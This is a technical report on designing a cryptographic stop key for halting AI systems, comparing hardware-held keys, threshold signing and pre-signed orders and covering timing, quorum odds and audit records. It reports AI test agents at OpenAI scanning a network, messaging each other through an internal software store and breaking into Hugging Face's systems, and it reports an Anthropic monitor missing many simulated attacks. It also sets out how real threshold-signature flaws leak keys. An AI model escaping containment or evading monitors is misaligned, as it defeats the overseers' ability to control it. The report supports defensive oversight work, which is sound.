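Because these bugs keep recurring in different libraries, specialists who met at a 2025 workshop decided to collect them in a public catalogue at mpcsec.org. Its contributors include people from zkSecurity, Trail of Bits and the cryptography companies Partisia and Zama. The catalogue sorts the bugs into six categories, such as missing checks on inputs, faulty recovery after a failure, and failures of context binding. Each entry explains a mistake and how to avoid it, with examples from real software. The catalogue also includes instructions for AI models that review code. A company could require its auditors to go through every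 entry, though a list of known mistakes may not lead them to a new combination like the one at THORChain.

A context-binding failure occurs when a program accepts a signature for a purpose that its signers did not intend. For example, the NEAR blockchain's joint signing software let the same key sign any data a user supplied and also certify transactions on other blockchains. A user could have data signed and then present the signature as a certificate. Developers fixed this by giving each key a single purpose. A stop key that also signed software updates would create the same risk.

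### How much protection infrequent signing gives

A stop key signs far less often than a cryptocurrency wallet. If the company holds a drill every quarter and the attacker's device joins one signing session each time, attacks that need many sessions become very slow. The table compares their pace with that of the THORChain thief.

| Signing sessions needed | Example | One session a quarter | One every four minutes |
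|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BitGo's former protocol, and most TSSHOCK targets | The first drill | The first session |
| 16 | GG18 and GG20 with the shorter mask | 4 years | About an hour |
| 256 | Lindell17 | 64 years | About 18 hours |
| 1,000,000 for each other keyholder | GG18 and GG20 with the original mask | 250,000 years | About 8 years |

The quarterly figures hold only if failed attempts are as rare as successful ones. THORChain's validators kept retrying with the machine that had caused the failures, and each retry gave the thief another session. ROAST, the method for dealing with unresponsive FROST signers, does not let a keyholder who spoils a session join another. A company using any threshold scheme could similarly exclude a device after its first unexplained failure until someone has inspected it. A 3-of-7 group could exclude four devices and still have a quorum.

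Successful sessions also add up. If each drill consists of three test signatures and the attacker's device takes part in all of them, the device reaches 16 sessions at the sixth drill, 15 months after the first. Rotating the trios would slow this down.

Refreshing the shares after each drill should help more. Remainders from an old share do not combine with remainders from a new one, so an attacker would have to collect all the remainders needed within one quarter. Frequent replacement can still fail, as it did at THORChain, which normally created new vault keys every three days. The thief ran hundreds of sessions during the life of one key. Each refresh also gives a dishonest participant another chance to publish bad numbers if the software has a flaw like TSSHOCK. A limit on retries and up-to-date software are therefore still necessary even when shares are refreshed.

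Signing infrequently does not protect against an attack that takes only one session, or against someone who raises the threshold during key generation. A 3-of-7 quorum should require three dishonest keyholders to issue a false stop and five to block a real one. If the software had both kinds of flaw, one dishonest keyholder could do either. A company would choose its keyholders carefully, whereas THORChain admitted anyone with a large enough deposit. But an attacker who takes over an honest keyholder's laptop can send the same false numbers as a dishonest keyholder.

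### What changes with Schnorr signatures

The usual response to these attacks is to use FROST or another Schnorr scheme. Signers in those schemes don't have to multiply two secrets together, so they need no Paillier keys and avoid the attacks on those keys and their supporting proofs. In the THORChain theft, for example, the network's Solana funds, whose keys use a Schnorr-type signature, were never exposed. THORChain now plans to move to a Schnorr scheme, to DKLS, or to both. DKLS is a family of threshold ECDSA protocols that avoids malformed Paillier keys by using oblivious transfer instead of Paillier encryption. However, auditors found one DKLS implementation in which a consistency check passed or failed depending on secret digits, so an attacker could learn the key from repeated failures.

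Schnorr schemes have also had serious flaws. The flaw that allowed the threshold to be raised secretly affected more FROST implementations than ECDSA ones. In Binance's library, the code that creates shares rejected 0 as a participant's number, because the polynomial's value at 0 is the key itself, but it did not reject numbers that wrap around to 0. In the example modulo 11, a participant who claimed to be keyholder 11 would receive f(11) = f(0) = 5, the whole key. The same library's version of Ed25519 let one participant plant a defect in the joint public key, after which only about one signing attempt in eight produced a valid signature. Developers have since fixed both flaws in the library.

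These mistakes are simpler than the ones at THORChain, and an auditor can check for them in far less code, which is a good reason to prefer FROST to threshold ECDSA for a new stop key. FROST does not protect the devices that hold the shares, as Chainflip found out in November 2026.

On 21 November a thief took about $12.6 million from Chainflip's vaults, using valid signatures that the network had never requested, according to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026). Signing required 100 of 150 validators, and the network changed the key every three days (White, *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*). Chainflip blames a memory-handling flaw in a networking library, not the signing protocol. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* summarises its explanation, parts of which are still unconfirmed: the thief registered as a candidate validator the day before the theft, which was enough to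 open connections to the existing validators, then used the flaw to run programs on their machines and copy their shares of the key.

A quorum of 100 gave little protection because the validators ran the same vulnerable library. The seven devices of a stop key would need to run different networking software as well as different FROST software. They should also accept connections only from each other and the coordinators, and only during a drill or a real stop.

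Chainflip had new keys in service by 08:21 that morning, but at 11:24 the thief used the old key to take another 10.5 bitcoin it still controlled, according to Onchain Diary. A stolen stop key would also remain dangerous after it was replaced, because a thief could keep signing false stops until every verifier rejected it.

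## Time from decision to valid stop order

A stop order that arrives a day late may be useless, however well the company guards its key. Seven steps take time between an AI system going wrong and its machines halting:

1. Staff or monitoring software notice a problem.
2. Staff check that the alarm is real.
3. Someone reaches enough keyholders.
4. The keyholders get to the HSM, or to their own devices.
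5. They decide whether to sign.
6. The HSM or the devices compute the signature.
7. The order reaches the verifiers, which check it and act.

The choice between a hardware-held key and threshold signing matters most for step 4. It also affects step 3, because keyholders who don't have to travel can live anywhere.

### Noticing a problem and checking the alarm

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day, according to its technical report on the incident. No signing method would have shortened that delay.

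OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop the evaluation. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation, whose agents were using an internal software store to post messages to each other. The on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation because they saw no need. Agents in later runs reached the public internet on 8 July.

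OpenAI has since set time limits. Its monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning and actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. In September it told members of Congress Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities (The Next Web, 2026).

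Under this rule, staff who are still unsure after half an hour should pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The rule helps only if the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 simulated attacks with ten trials each. The monitoring missed 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

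A company with a stop key could save time by calling the keyholders when the alarm arrives instead of after staff have checked it. If the check takes 30 minutes and reaching the keyholders takes 20, doing both at once saves 20 minutes. The keyholders would also get more false alarms and may start to ignore them, so the company should call them only for the most severe alerts.

### How quickly people can use a hardware-held key

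IANA's policy requires its staff to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. In practice, planning starts six months ahead, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. A routine ceremony lasts about three hours, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, but staff often set aside more time.

Signing takes very little of that time. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) list log files whose names show when each signing run began. Each run produces the signatures for a full quarter.

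| Ceremony | Time set aside | Scheduled start to first signing run | First signing run to last | Sets signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | 4.5 hours | 102 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 12 August 2026 | 4 hours | 121 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 |
| 12 November 2026 | 4.5 hours | 85 minutes | 14 minutes | 4 |

IANA needed about an hour and a half to two hours to start signing, even with everyone already in the building, because participants had to open safes, check seals, start the laptop and unlock the HSM. Each further set took around five minutes. A company could cut the preparation to perhaps ten minutes by keeping the HSM in a guarded room and letting keyholders carry their cards. Travel would then be the longest delay, and the company would give up some of the inspection that protects the root key.

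IANA's emergency provisions take less than 30 days but are still slow for an AI stop. Under its plan for an emergency key change, staff can restore essential operations, including signing, within 48 hours. If neither site is usable, the disaster recovery procedure is for staff to create a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere, on camera, and publish the matching public key.

The root zone can wait for a replacement key because Verisign always has signatures in reserve. If IANA discovers at a ceremony that it has lost the key, Verisign still has at least 33 days' worth. That covers the 48 hours for creating an interim key and the 30 days' notice that resolver operators must get to install it, with one day to spare. A stop key has no such reserve, so a company that lost one would need a second public key already in its verifiers and keyholders who could quickly reach the matching private key.

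### How IANA signed nine months ahead

In February 2020 ICANN realised that the pandemic might prevent the Crypto Officers from travelling to the April ceremony. One option was to use their credentials in their absence, by having them send in their box keys or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this "will shatter confidence" in the system of outside keyholders.

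ICANN did it anyway, with its board's approval. The officers' keys went to different ICANN employees around Los Angeles, who kept them until the ceremony. Seven people met in the secure facility on 23 April, and the officers took part over the internet. The group produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, to avoid repeating this during 2020.

IANA's policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. Sixteen days before the ceremony, IANA amended it to allow later expiry dates in a disaster. Under the current version, IANA must store the extra signatures both at a key facility and off site until they come within the 180-day limit. IANA and Verisign must both consent to making them, and executives at both organisations must approve. IANA sent the last set to Verisign on 16 November, nearly seven months after the ceremony (Pavez, 2020).

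IANA also signs in advance for different outcomes. At the November 2026 ceremony, during the root key change, it signed four alternative sets. The log names show one moves the change forward, one extends the current phase, and two reverse the change.

### Pre-signed stop orders

A company could prepare for an emergency in the same way. At a quarterly ceremony, the keyholders would sign stop orders the company might need over the next three months and lock them away. In an emergency, someone would only have to take out the right order and send it. The HSM could stay in its safe, and nobody would have to travel.

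Suppose the company wants five orders: one to halt everything, one for each of its three main models, and one to cut the agents' internet access. Following IANA, it could divide the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and sign a separate copy of each order for each slot, making 45 copies. At IANA's pace of about five minutes for nine signatures, the keyholders could sign them all in less than half an hour.

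The main danger of signing a stop order in advance is theft. A thief who stole IANA's stockpile of signatures in 2020 would have gained little, because the signatures covered lists of keys that IANA meant to publish anyway. But anyone who has a pre-signed stop order can halt the machines. If the order is kept in a drawer in the control room, one person with access to the drawer can trigger a stop that was supposed to require a 3-of-7 quorum.

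Encrypting the orders can restore the quorum. The company would encrypt each order with its own random key and use Shamir's method to split that key into seven shares, any three of which recover it. In an emergency, three keyholders could read their shares for one order over the phone to the engineer on duty. Those shares would let the engineer's computer decrypt only that order, which is about to go out anyway. The computer that encrypts the orders would handle all of them in unencrypted form, so the company should use an offline one and wipe it afterwards.

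With 45 separately encrypted orders, each keyholder would store 45 shares, perhaps in numbered envelopes. Using one encryption key per slot would reduce this to nine shares, but opening one order would then expose the other four for that slot.

Expiry dates limit what a thief can do with a stolen order, but if the company postpones a ceremony, its last orders expire and it must unlock the HSM to sign a new one. Letting consecutive orders overlap, as IANA's signatures do, would give the company some leeway. The verifiers also need accurate clocks, because an attacker could make an expired order work again by setting a clock back, or make a valid one fail by setting it forward.

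An order signed in advance may have the wrong scope by the time someone needs it. Keyholders who sign in January cannot name a model that the company releases in March. Orders that name a cluster of machines or a type of workload should stay usable longer than orders that name a model, but they may halt more than necessary. A company could also have the keyholders sign a new set whenever it deployed an important system. The keyholders would still need to be able to sign a new order for an incident that none of the prepared orders fits.

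Verifiers should record which serial numbers they have already acted on. If they instead rejected every number lower than the last one they accepted, sending order 45 would cancel orders 1 to 44. If a signed order goes missing, the keyholders would have to sign a cancellation and get it to every verifier before a thief used the order.

Pre-signed orders cannot work with verifiers like Petrie's chips, which demand a signature over a new random number each time.

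### Joint signing takes seconds

With threshold signing, keyholders don't have to travel or sign anything in advance. FROST needs two exchanges between the coordinator and the keyholders' devices. Light takes about a tenth of a second to travel through 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre, the distance to the other side of the world. Two round trips therefore take at least 0.4 seconds for the most distant keyholder, and real connections might take twice as long. Each device also does a few elliptic-curve calculations, and an ordinary laptop can do thousands of those a second. Even in the ROAST test with 33 saboteurs, signing took seconds.

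Threshold ECDSA needs at least three rounds in the best current designs, or about 0.6 seconds of message travel time over the same distance. It also needs more computation and larger messages than FROST. It is probably slower by a few seconds at most, so a company choosing between them for a stop key should base the decision on security rather than speed.

The human steps take far longer. A keyholder has to wake up, find the device, unlock it, read the order and perhaps ask a question. The table gives rough estimates for a 3-of-7 group, measured from when staff have confirmed the alarm and assuming an hour's travel to the HSM.

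| Step | HSM in a root-key-style ceremony | HSM with cards carried by keyholders | Threshold signing | Pre-signed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach three keyholders | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Travel | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | None | None |
| Prepare the equipment | 85 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decide | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
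| Sign, or decrypt the order | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Seconds | 2 minutes |
| Deliver | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | About 3 hours | About 1 hour 40 minutes | About half an hour | About half an hour |

Pre-signing makes a hardware-held key about as fast as threshold signing if one of the prepared orders fits the situation. If none does, the company must use the slower procedure, whereas threshold keyholders can sign a new order as quickly as a prepared one.

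The minute allowed for delivery assumes that verifiers regularly check several servers for new orders and that the data centre has software ready to carry them out. OpenAI was still building such software after the Hugging Face incident, to let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. A data centre that has lost its connection will not receive the order.

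### How THORChain halted its network

THORChain's shutdown on 15 May 2026 shows how long people in different places can take to agree on a halt in a real emergency. After a thief had emptied one of its vaults, THORChain's validators voted on the blockchain to shut down the rest of the network. Each validator sent its own vote and the software counted them, so the process was closer to separate signatures than to a threshold signature.

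THORChain had three ways to halt, which THORChain (2026) explains in its first report on the theft:

- Each validator's software compares the balances that a vault should have with what it really has. If more than 66% of validators find over 1% missing on one of the connected blockchains, trading on that chain stops automatically.
- Any one validator can pause trading for 720 blocks, or about an hour. Each further validator who joins in adds an hour, and each who objects takes an hour off. A validator can do this only once in about three days.
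- Three validators can halt trading, signing or the whole network until others vote to lift the halt. Four can overturn their decision, five can reinstate it, and so on.

The automatic checks reacted first, detecting the missing money within minutes. By about 52 minutes after the theft, they had halted trading and signing on six blockchains.

Operators began to investigate when activity did not resume. Between 09:08 and 09:41 UTC, a community member noticed suspicious transfers and called for a global halt. One operator then paused trading, and others added their hours to the pause, for a total of 18 to 20 validators. Meanwhile, the operators coordinated the formal votes on the chat service Discord.

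The votes to halt trading and signing took effect one block apart. The global halt followed about 13 minutes later, calculated at 720 blocks an hour. About 21 minutes after that, a final vote froze the list of validators, so the thief's machine could not leave and no new attacker could join. THORChain reports in its summary that the full halt came within about two hours of the alarm, but gives about one hour in its detailed timeline.

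These validators had a strong financial interest in acting quickly, their machines were already online, and any three of them were enough. They still needed an hour or more, and must have spent most of it working out what had happened and agreeing what to do. Using a stop key within half an hour therefore looks achievable only if the keyholders have practised.

The one-hour pause is worth copying because it would give keyholders time to form a quorum. A company could let any keyholder halt a system for an hour with a personal key. If each keyholder could do this once every three days, one hostile keyholder could cause at most an hour's outage in that time, and all seven could cause at most seven hours. The verifiers would need to store seven extra public keys and enforce the limits.

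### The odds of reaching a quorum

If each keyholder answers in time with probability p, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least M of seven answer is the sum of

C(7, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ

for every k from M to 7, where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from seven. With p = 0.5, all 128 combinations of answering and not answering are equally likely. Fewer than three people answer in 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 of them, so a quorum of three forms in the other 99, a probability of 0.77.

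| Chance that each keyholder answers in time | At least 3 of 7 answer | At least 4 of 7 answer | At least 5 of 7 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 0.974 |

A 5-of-7 quorum makes a false stop harder, but if each keyholder answers only half the time, it would fail in more than three out of four emergencies. Increasing the number of keyholders from seven to ten would raise the chance that at least three answer from 0.77 to 0.95 at the same response rate, but it would also give an attacker three more people to try to bribe.

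The real odds are worse because keyholders tend to be unreachable at the same time. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a single fault, such as a failure of the paging service, cuts off all seven. The chance of reaching three is then at most 98%, even if each keyholder still answers 90% of the time on average. A blocked stop becomes more than a hundred times as likely as in the table. An AI system that is attacking the company's own network could cause such a fault, so keyholders need a second way to receive calls that does not depend on that network.

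Sleep has a similar effect. Suppose each keyholder answers with probability 0.9 during the sixteen hours they are awake and 0.3 during the eight hours they are asleep. The average is 0.7, for which the table gives a 97% chance of reaching a quorum of three. But if all seven keyholders live in the same time zone, the chance of a quorum is only 35% at night and averages 78% over the whole day. If the company spreads them around the world so that five are awake and two asleep at any time, the chance is always 99.6%.

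Threshold signing and encrypted pre-signed orders both let keyholders live far apart. If keyholders have to reach an HSM within an hour, they must all live near it, so they will sleep at the same hours and one snowstorm could delay them all. A second site on another continent would help only if three of the keyholders living near it can answer. However, keyholders near an HSM can still drive to it when the internet is down, while threshold signers need a working connection between their devices.

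A company can measure its odds of reaching enough keyholders in time by paging them at random hours and recording how often at least three answer the same page within the time limit. Averaging each person's response rate would hide the nights when nobody answers.

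## Showing afterwards who authorised a stop

After a stop, the company will have to account for it. Customers who lost service will ask who ordered the halt, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require an audit after a government-ordered shutdown. An auditor would have three questions:

1. Which keyholders took part?
2. What did each of them see, and what did they approve?
3. Has anyone used the key at any other time?

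A blocked stop needs explaining too, but it leaves no signature to examine. The auditor would have to work from records of whom the company called, who answered and who refused.

### What a ceremony leaves behind

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* (2025) aims to make every use of the root key, and every entry to the two sites, traceable to a person and a time. The main record of who took part is a printed script, which the internal witness annotates during the ceremony. The annotated copy is the official log. Everyone in the room signs the script, and the witness attests that the group followed it.

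For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA published the proposed and annotated scripts, so anyone can compare the plan with what happened. It also published a recording of the live broadcast, film from three audit cameras, a log for each of the four signing runs, and the logs of the laptop and the HSM. The films and logs help with the second question, because viewers can see what the participants did and the signing software must log its checks of Verisign's request.

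The third question concerns the months between ceremonies. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025), after each ceremony staff compile a bundle of evidence covering the whole period since the last bundle. It includes the door system's record of entries, failed attempts, changes to access rights, alarms and emergency overrides.

The tamper-evident bags are numbered for the same reason. In the script that Packet Clearing House used in 2012, the administrator reads out the number on each bag while a witness checks it against the previous ceremony's script. Anyone who had opened a bag in the meantime would have needed a new bag with a different number.

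At least two people in different roles review each bundle. Staff then seal the original and a copy and keep them in separate places for at least ten years. Anyone who consults a bundle later must sign a log sheet stored with it.

An accounting firm also audits the system every year, and an outside auditor watches the ceremonies. IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive root key audit without an exception, for the year to November 2025. The archive in IANA's *Audit Programs* lists sixteen such audits, going back to June 2010, so none has recorded an exception. One covers 2020, when a safe jammed and ICANN's employees used the absent officers' box keys. A clean audit therefore means that the auditors found the controls effective, but it doesn't rule out unusual events.

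### Copies that no camera can film

Outsiders can check a ceremony closely, but they mostly have to trust IANA about what happens in the months between ceremonies. The files from the November ceremony include no separate door log, and IANA's policy forbids staff from showing system logs to outsiders without special approval.

The auditors' work also centres on the ceremonies. ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023 describes a system that runs from the start of a ceremony to its close. The description leaves out the door systems, and the auditors did not examine the controls of the company that hosts the sites.

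Even complete records would not show the use of a stolen copy of the key. If someone extracted the key two years ago through a flaw in an HSM, they could now sign with it on their own computer. They would not have to open a door or tear a tamper-evident bag, and the HSM in the safe would have nothing to log. An auditor could then wrongly conclude from accurate records that nobody had used the key.

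A compromised HSM is just as hard to detect, because it writes its own log. Altered firmware like that in Ledger's attack could make an extra signature and omit it from the log. Neither the cameras nor the people in the room can see what the chip computes.

IANA can at least destroy devices that no longer need the key. It retired two old HSMs at the August 2026 ceremony and published a certificate that their critical components had been destroyed. This removes two known copies of the key, but a certificate can't prove that no others exist.

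A company could keep the same evidence for a hardware-held stop key, with two changes. It should not broadcast a real stop live, because an attacker might be watching, but it could publish the film later. The cameras should run all the time, so nobody has to set them up in an emergency.

### A signature that names nobody

With threshold signing there is usually no room to film, and the signature does not help to identify the signers. In the 2-of-3 example modulo 11, the shares were 8, 0 and 3 and the whole key was 5. If the combined nonce is 10 and the challenge is 3, every pair of keyholders produces the same result:

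| Who signs | Their answers | Signature value z |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders 1 and 2 | 8 and 6 | 14 = 3 |
| Keyholders 1 and 3 | 7 and 7 | 14 = 3 |
| Keyholders 2 and 3 | 6 and 8 | 14 = 3 |
| A thief with the whole key | None | 10 + 3·5 = 25 = 3 |

FROST signers pick new nonces each time, so two signatures on the same order differ, but the difference doesn't reveal who signed. Any of the 35 possible trios in a 3-of-7 group could equally have produced a given signature, and so could a thief who combined three stolen shares. The signature therefore contains no evidence of key extraction.

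The coordinator can check each keyholder's answer during signing and could save it, but saved answers are poor evidence of who authorised a stop, because any M keyholders who pool their shares can work out everyone else's shares. In the example, keyholders 1 and 2 could reconstruct the line 5 + 3x, compute keyholder 3's share, and produce answers in that person's name. Three dishonest keyholders in a 3-of-7 group could sign a false stop and leave a record naming three colleagues instead.

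### Approval records beside the signature

To show later who authorised a stop, the company can give each keyholder a second, personal key that is unrelated to the shares. Before contributing to the joint signature, the keyholder uses this key to sign a record containing the order's hash, its serial number and the time. The company stores these records with the order. The machines check only the threshold signature, whereas in a scheme with separate signatures the verifier counts the personal signatures itself. The personal key should be on a separate device with its own button or fingerprint reader, because malware that could use both the personal key and the share could sign the record as well as contribute to the joint signature.

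Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes a format for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that publishes internet standards, and it expires in January 2027. It is meant for risky actions by AI agents, such as moving large sums of money. Each approver signs a hash of the exact action, on a device that first verifies the user. The quorum is complete only if

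- every signature is valid and covers the same action
- the approvers are different people with different keys
- each approver is on the list for that action, in the right role
- they all signed within a set time, by default 15 minutes after the first signature.

Anyone with the receipt and the rules can repeat these checks offline. In the strictest mode, each signature also covers a hash of the previous approver's record, so nobody can change the order of approvals later.

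Schrock distinguishes a quorum of people from shared custody of a secret. He writes that combining shares "proves only that enough shares were combined". One person might have collected three of them. Under the draft, therefore, nobody may describe shared custody as human authorisation unless each shareholder also goes through the approval procedure. The draft refers to schemes that reassemble a secret, but the argument applies equally to FROST. It also applies to smartcards, because an HSM can register three cards but only witnesses and cameras can show that three people brought them.

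A valid approval does not prove what the approver saw. Schrock warns that a dishonest coordinator could show approvers different descriptions of the same action and still collect valid signatures. The draft recommends showing each later approver the earlier decisions, at least for high-value approvals made in a fixed order. It also recommends recording when each person received the request, first viewed it and approved it, since an approval two seconds after viewing suggests that the person did not read it. The operator's server supplies those times, so an auditor should treat them with caution. Adding approvers may not help, because each may assume that the others have checked.

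Two features need adapting for a stop key. Schrock's rules treat anything unclear as a refusal, which is sensible when refusing leaves money where it is. If machines applied the same rule to stop orders, one damaged receipt could keep a dangerous AI system running. The receipts should therefore serve as evidence, not as a condition for halting. The 15-minute limit is also tight for people who may be asleep when called.

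However, Schrock's scheme lets an approver sign a denial, which is worth copying because it would help an auditor find out why a stop was blocked.

The draft is still at an early stage. It comes with eleven test cases and three programs that must agree on them, but all three programs are in one repository, and Schrock does not count them as independent implementations. The scheme can only show whose keys approved the action, and does not prevent a full quorum from colluding or giving in to threats.

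### Seven thousand simulated approvals

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) is about the opposite decision, who may restart an AI agent after it has halted. The software halts the agent when its behaviour drifts too far from a baseline, and a person must then decide whether it may resume. The software assembles the evidence, including the time, the cause and a fingerprint of the agent's activity log. The person adds their name, decision and reasons, then signs the whole record. The agent cannot forge the signature, and any later change to the evidence invalidates the signature.

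One signature is enough by default, but Fernandez also describes an optional version in which operators require separate signatures from several people for important decisions. The experiment on this version had three signers, called Alice, Bob and Carol, and ran 1,000 events in each of seven scenarios:

| Signatures supplied | Number required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | Accepted |
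| Alice and Bob | 2 | Accepted |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 3 | Accepted |
| Alice | 2 | Rejected: too few signatures |
| Alice and Bob | 3 | Rejected: too few signatures |
| Alice, and a forged signature for Bob | 2 | Rejected: invalid signature |
| Alice, counted twice | 2 | Rejected: duplicate signer |

The program gave the expected answer every time, so its counting rule works in these cases. The repetitions add little, because each one applies the same rule to new data. The experiment provides almost no evidence about real keyholders, because Alice, Bob and Carol were keys generated by software, and nobody had to read an order, resist a threat or keep a device safe. Fernandez explicitly leaves stolen keys out of scope.

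In another of the paper's experiments, a formula made the decisions in place of a person. Under its default settings, all 1,800 signed records allowed the agent to resume, and all of them passed the cryptographic checks. A keyholder who approved everything without reading it would leave equally valid records.

Fernandez also tested the log that stores the records. Each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry with a secret key, and the software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with the log, such as deleting an entry from the middle. But anyone with the secret key could rewrite the whole log. Fernandez did not test deleting the most recent entries, which would leave a shorter log that still looks intact.

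### A public log of every valid order

A company can guard against both kinds of tampering by sending the log's new fingerprint to several outsiders whenever it adds an order. It computes each fingerprint from the previous one and the new entry, so if it later changed or removed an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprints the outsiders had saved. A stop key signs so few orders that a simple chain of fingerprints is enough. Logs with millions of entries arrange the fingerprints in a tree instead, so that people can check one entry without downloading the rest.

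Every machine should also report each valid stop order it receives, including tests, and someone should compare these reports with the log. If an order is missing from the log or has no approval records, either the record-keeping failed or somebody else can sign. DigiNotar discovered its breach through a similar comparison with its office records.

Serial numbers make such a theft easier to detect. If the log ends at order 11 and a thief signs a false order 12, the keyholders' next genuine order will also be numbered 12. Two different, validly signed orders with the same number would show that something had gone wrong, even if the false one had looked routine.

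This also works for a hardware-held key, and it is the best available answer to the third question under either method. However, it reveals a stolen key only after the thief has used it. Machines could prevent even the first false stop by rejecting any order not yet in the log, but then an attacker could block a real stop by taking the log offline. It seems better for the machines to halt first and raise an alarm if no matching entry appears within a few minutes.

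Anyone could copy a published pre-signed order and use it, so the company should log only a single fingerprint computed from the order and its signature, and publish the order itself after using it. Outsiders cannot recover the order from the fingerprint by guessing its text, because they would have to guess the signature too.

### Whether to hide the keyholders' names

If approval records were public, anyone could see who had ordered a stop. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, offer a compromise called TAPS. Earlier threshold schemes were either private, revealing nothing about the signers, or accountable, identifying all of them. A TAPS signature reveals nothing about its signers to the public, but someone with a secret tracing key can identify them.

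The keyholders first make an accountable signature. A combiner, similar to FROST's coordinator, encrypts it for the holder of the tracing key and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid and comes from enough keyholders. The verifier checks the proof without learning who signed. This check requires special software, so a chip that accepts only Ed25519 could not use the scheme. Boneh and Komlo list more efficient versions as an open problem.

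Later work objects to the power TAPS gives individuals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, criticise TAPS for relying on a trusted combiner and a trusted tracer, and propose a decentralised version. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* points out that the tracer can identify signers at will, and adds witnesses to the tracing.

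A company could get much of the benefit with ordinary tools by encrypting the approval records and splitting the decryption key among three outsiders, so that any two of them could open the records after a disputed stop. However, the machines would still accept an order whose records were missing, whereas a TAPS verifier rejects a signature without a valid proof.

Keeping the keyholders' names secret makes it harder to bribe or threaten them. Keyholders may also fear their own employer if they halt a profitable model, so the people who can open the records should not all answer to the company's management.

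A false stop could shut down services that hospitals or banks depend on, and the people harmed would reasonably want to know who was responsible. Keyholders who expect to stay anonymous may also take less care. If the list of keyholders is also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the seven keyholders are independent or all work for the same executive.

The DNS root key's officers are publicly identified. For example, the slides from Hugo Salgado's public talk in April 2026, *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS* (Salgado, 2026), give his name, employer and role as a crypto officer. This publicity reduces his security relatively little, because an officer's metal key is useless on its own. A stop keyholder with a key share on a laptop at home is a more attractive target.

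On balance, a company should tell an independent auditor who every keyholder is and keep the names of those who approved each stop order sealed unless there is a dispute. It could publish the order and the number of approvals. It should not rely on the list of keyholders staying secret, since colleagues and relatives will notice years of drills and late-night calls.

Names also cannot show whether a keyholder acted freely, since someone who approves an order at home under threat produces the same record as a willing signer. At a ceremony, the other participants might notice something was wrong. Remote keyholders could instead have a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently alerts the company's security staff.

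## Standards, certified products and quantum-resistant signatures

A company can buy an HSM with a government certificate today, but the US standards agency NIST has no threshold signing standard to certify products against. In December 2026, US officials cast doubt on the signature formats that most threshold software produces. A company therefore needs to plan how it would replace the algorithm as well as the key.

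### What a FIPS certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices and software that perform cryptography. A maker has an independent laboratory test its product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart certify it if it passes. FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001 and its successor, FIPS 140-3, from 2019. Both have four levels, and a product's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any area.

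| Level | Protection of the hardware | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production quality | Anyone with access |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Anyone who can log in to an authorised role |
| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of the keys if someone opens a cover | Identified individuals |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any side and erases the keys | Identified individuals, with a second proof of identity under FIPS 140-3 |

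The laboratory also checks that the device computes each algorithm correctly and tests itself when it starts. It does not examine the safe, the laptop that sends the orders or the choice of keyholders. The HSM that Ledger's team took over had a level 3 certificate, so certification does not rule out bugs.

Each certificate covers particular firmware versions. When a maker fixes a flaw, its customers may have to choose for some months between the certified version and the repaired one. A company with a stop key should normally install the repair, unless a contract or regulator requires certified firmware.

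Until 15 March 2024, six weeks before it created the current root key, IANA required level 4 under FIPS 140-2 for the root key. It now also accepts level 3 under FIPS 140-3, even while the certificate is under review, which let it replace the discontinued Keyper with the Luna. Guarded rooms, safes and cameras provide much of the protection that a level 4 envelope would add. The step down is also smaller than it looks, because FIPS 140-3 requires protection or testing against abnormal temperatures and voltages at level 3, whereas FIPS 140-2 did so only at level 4.

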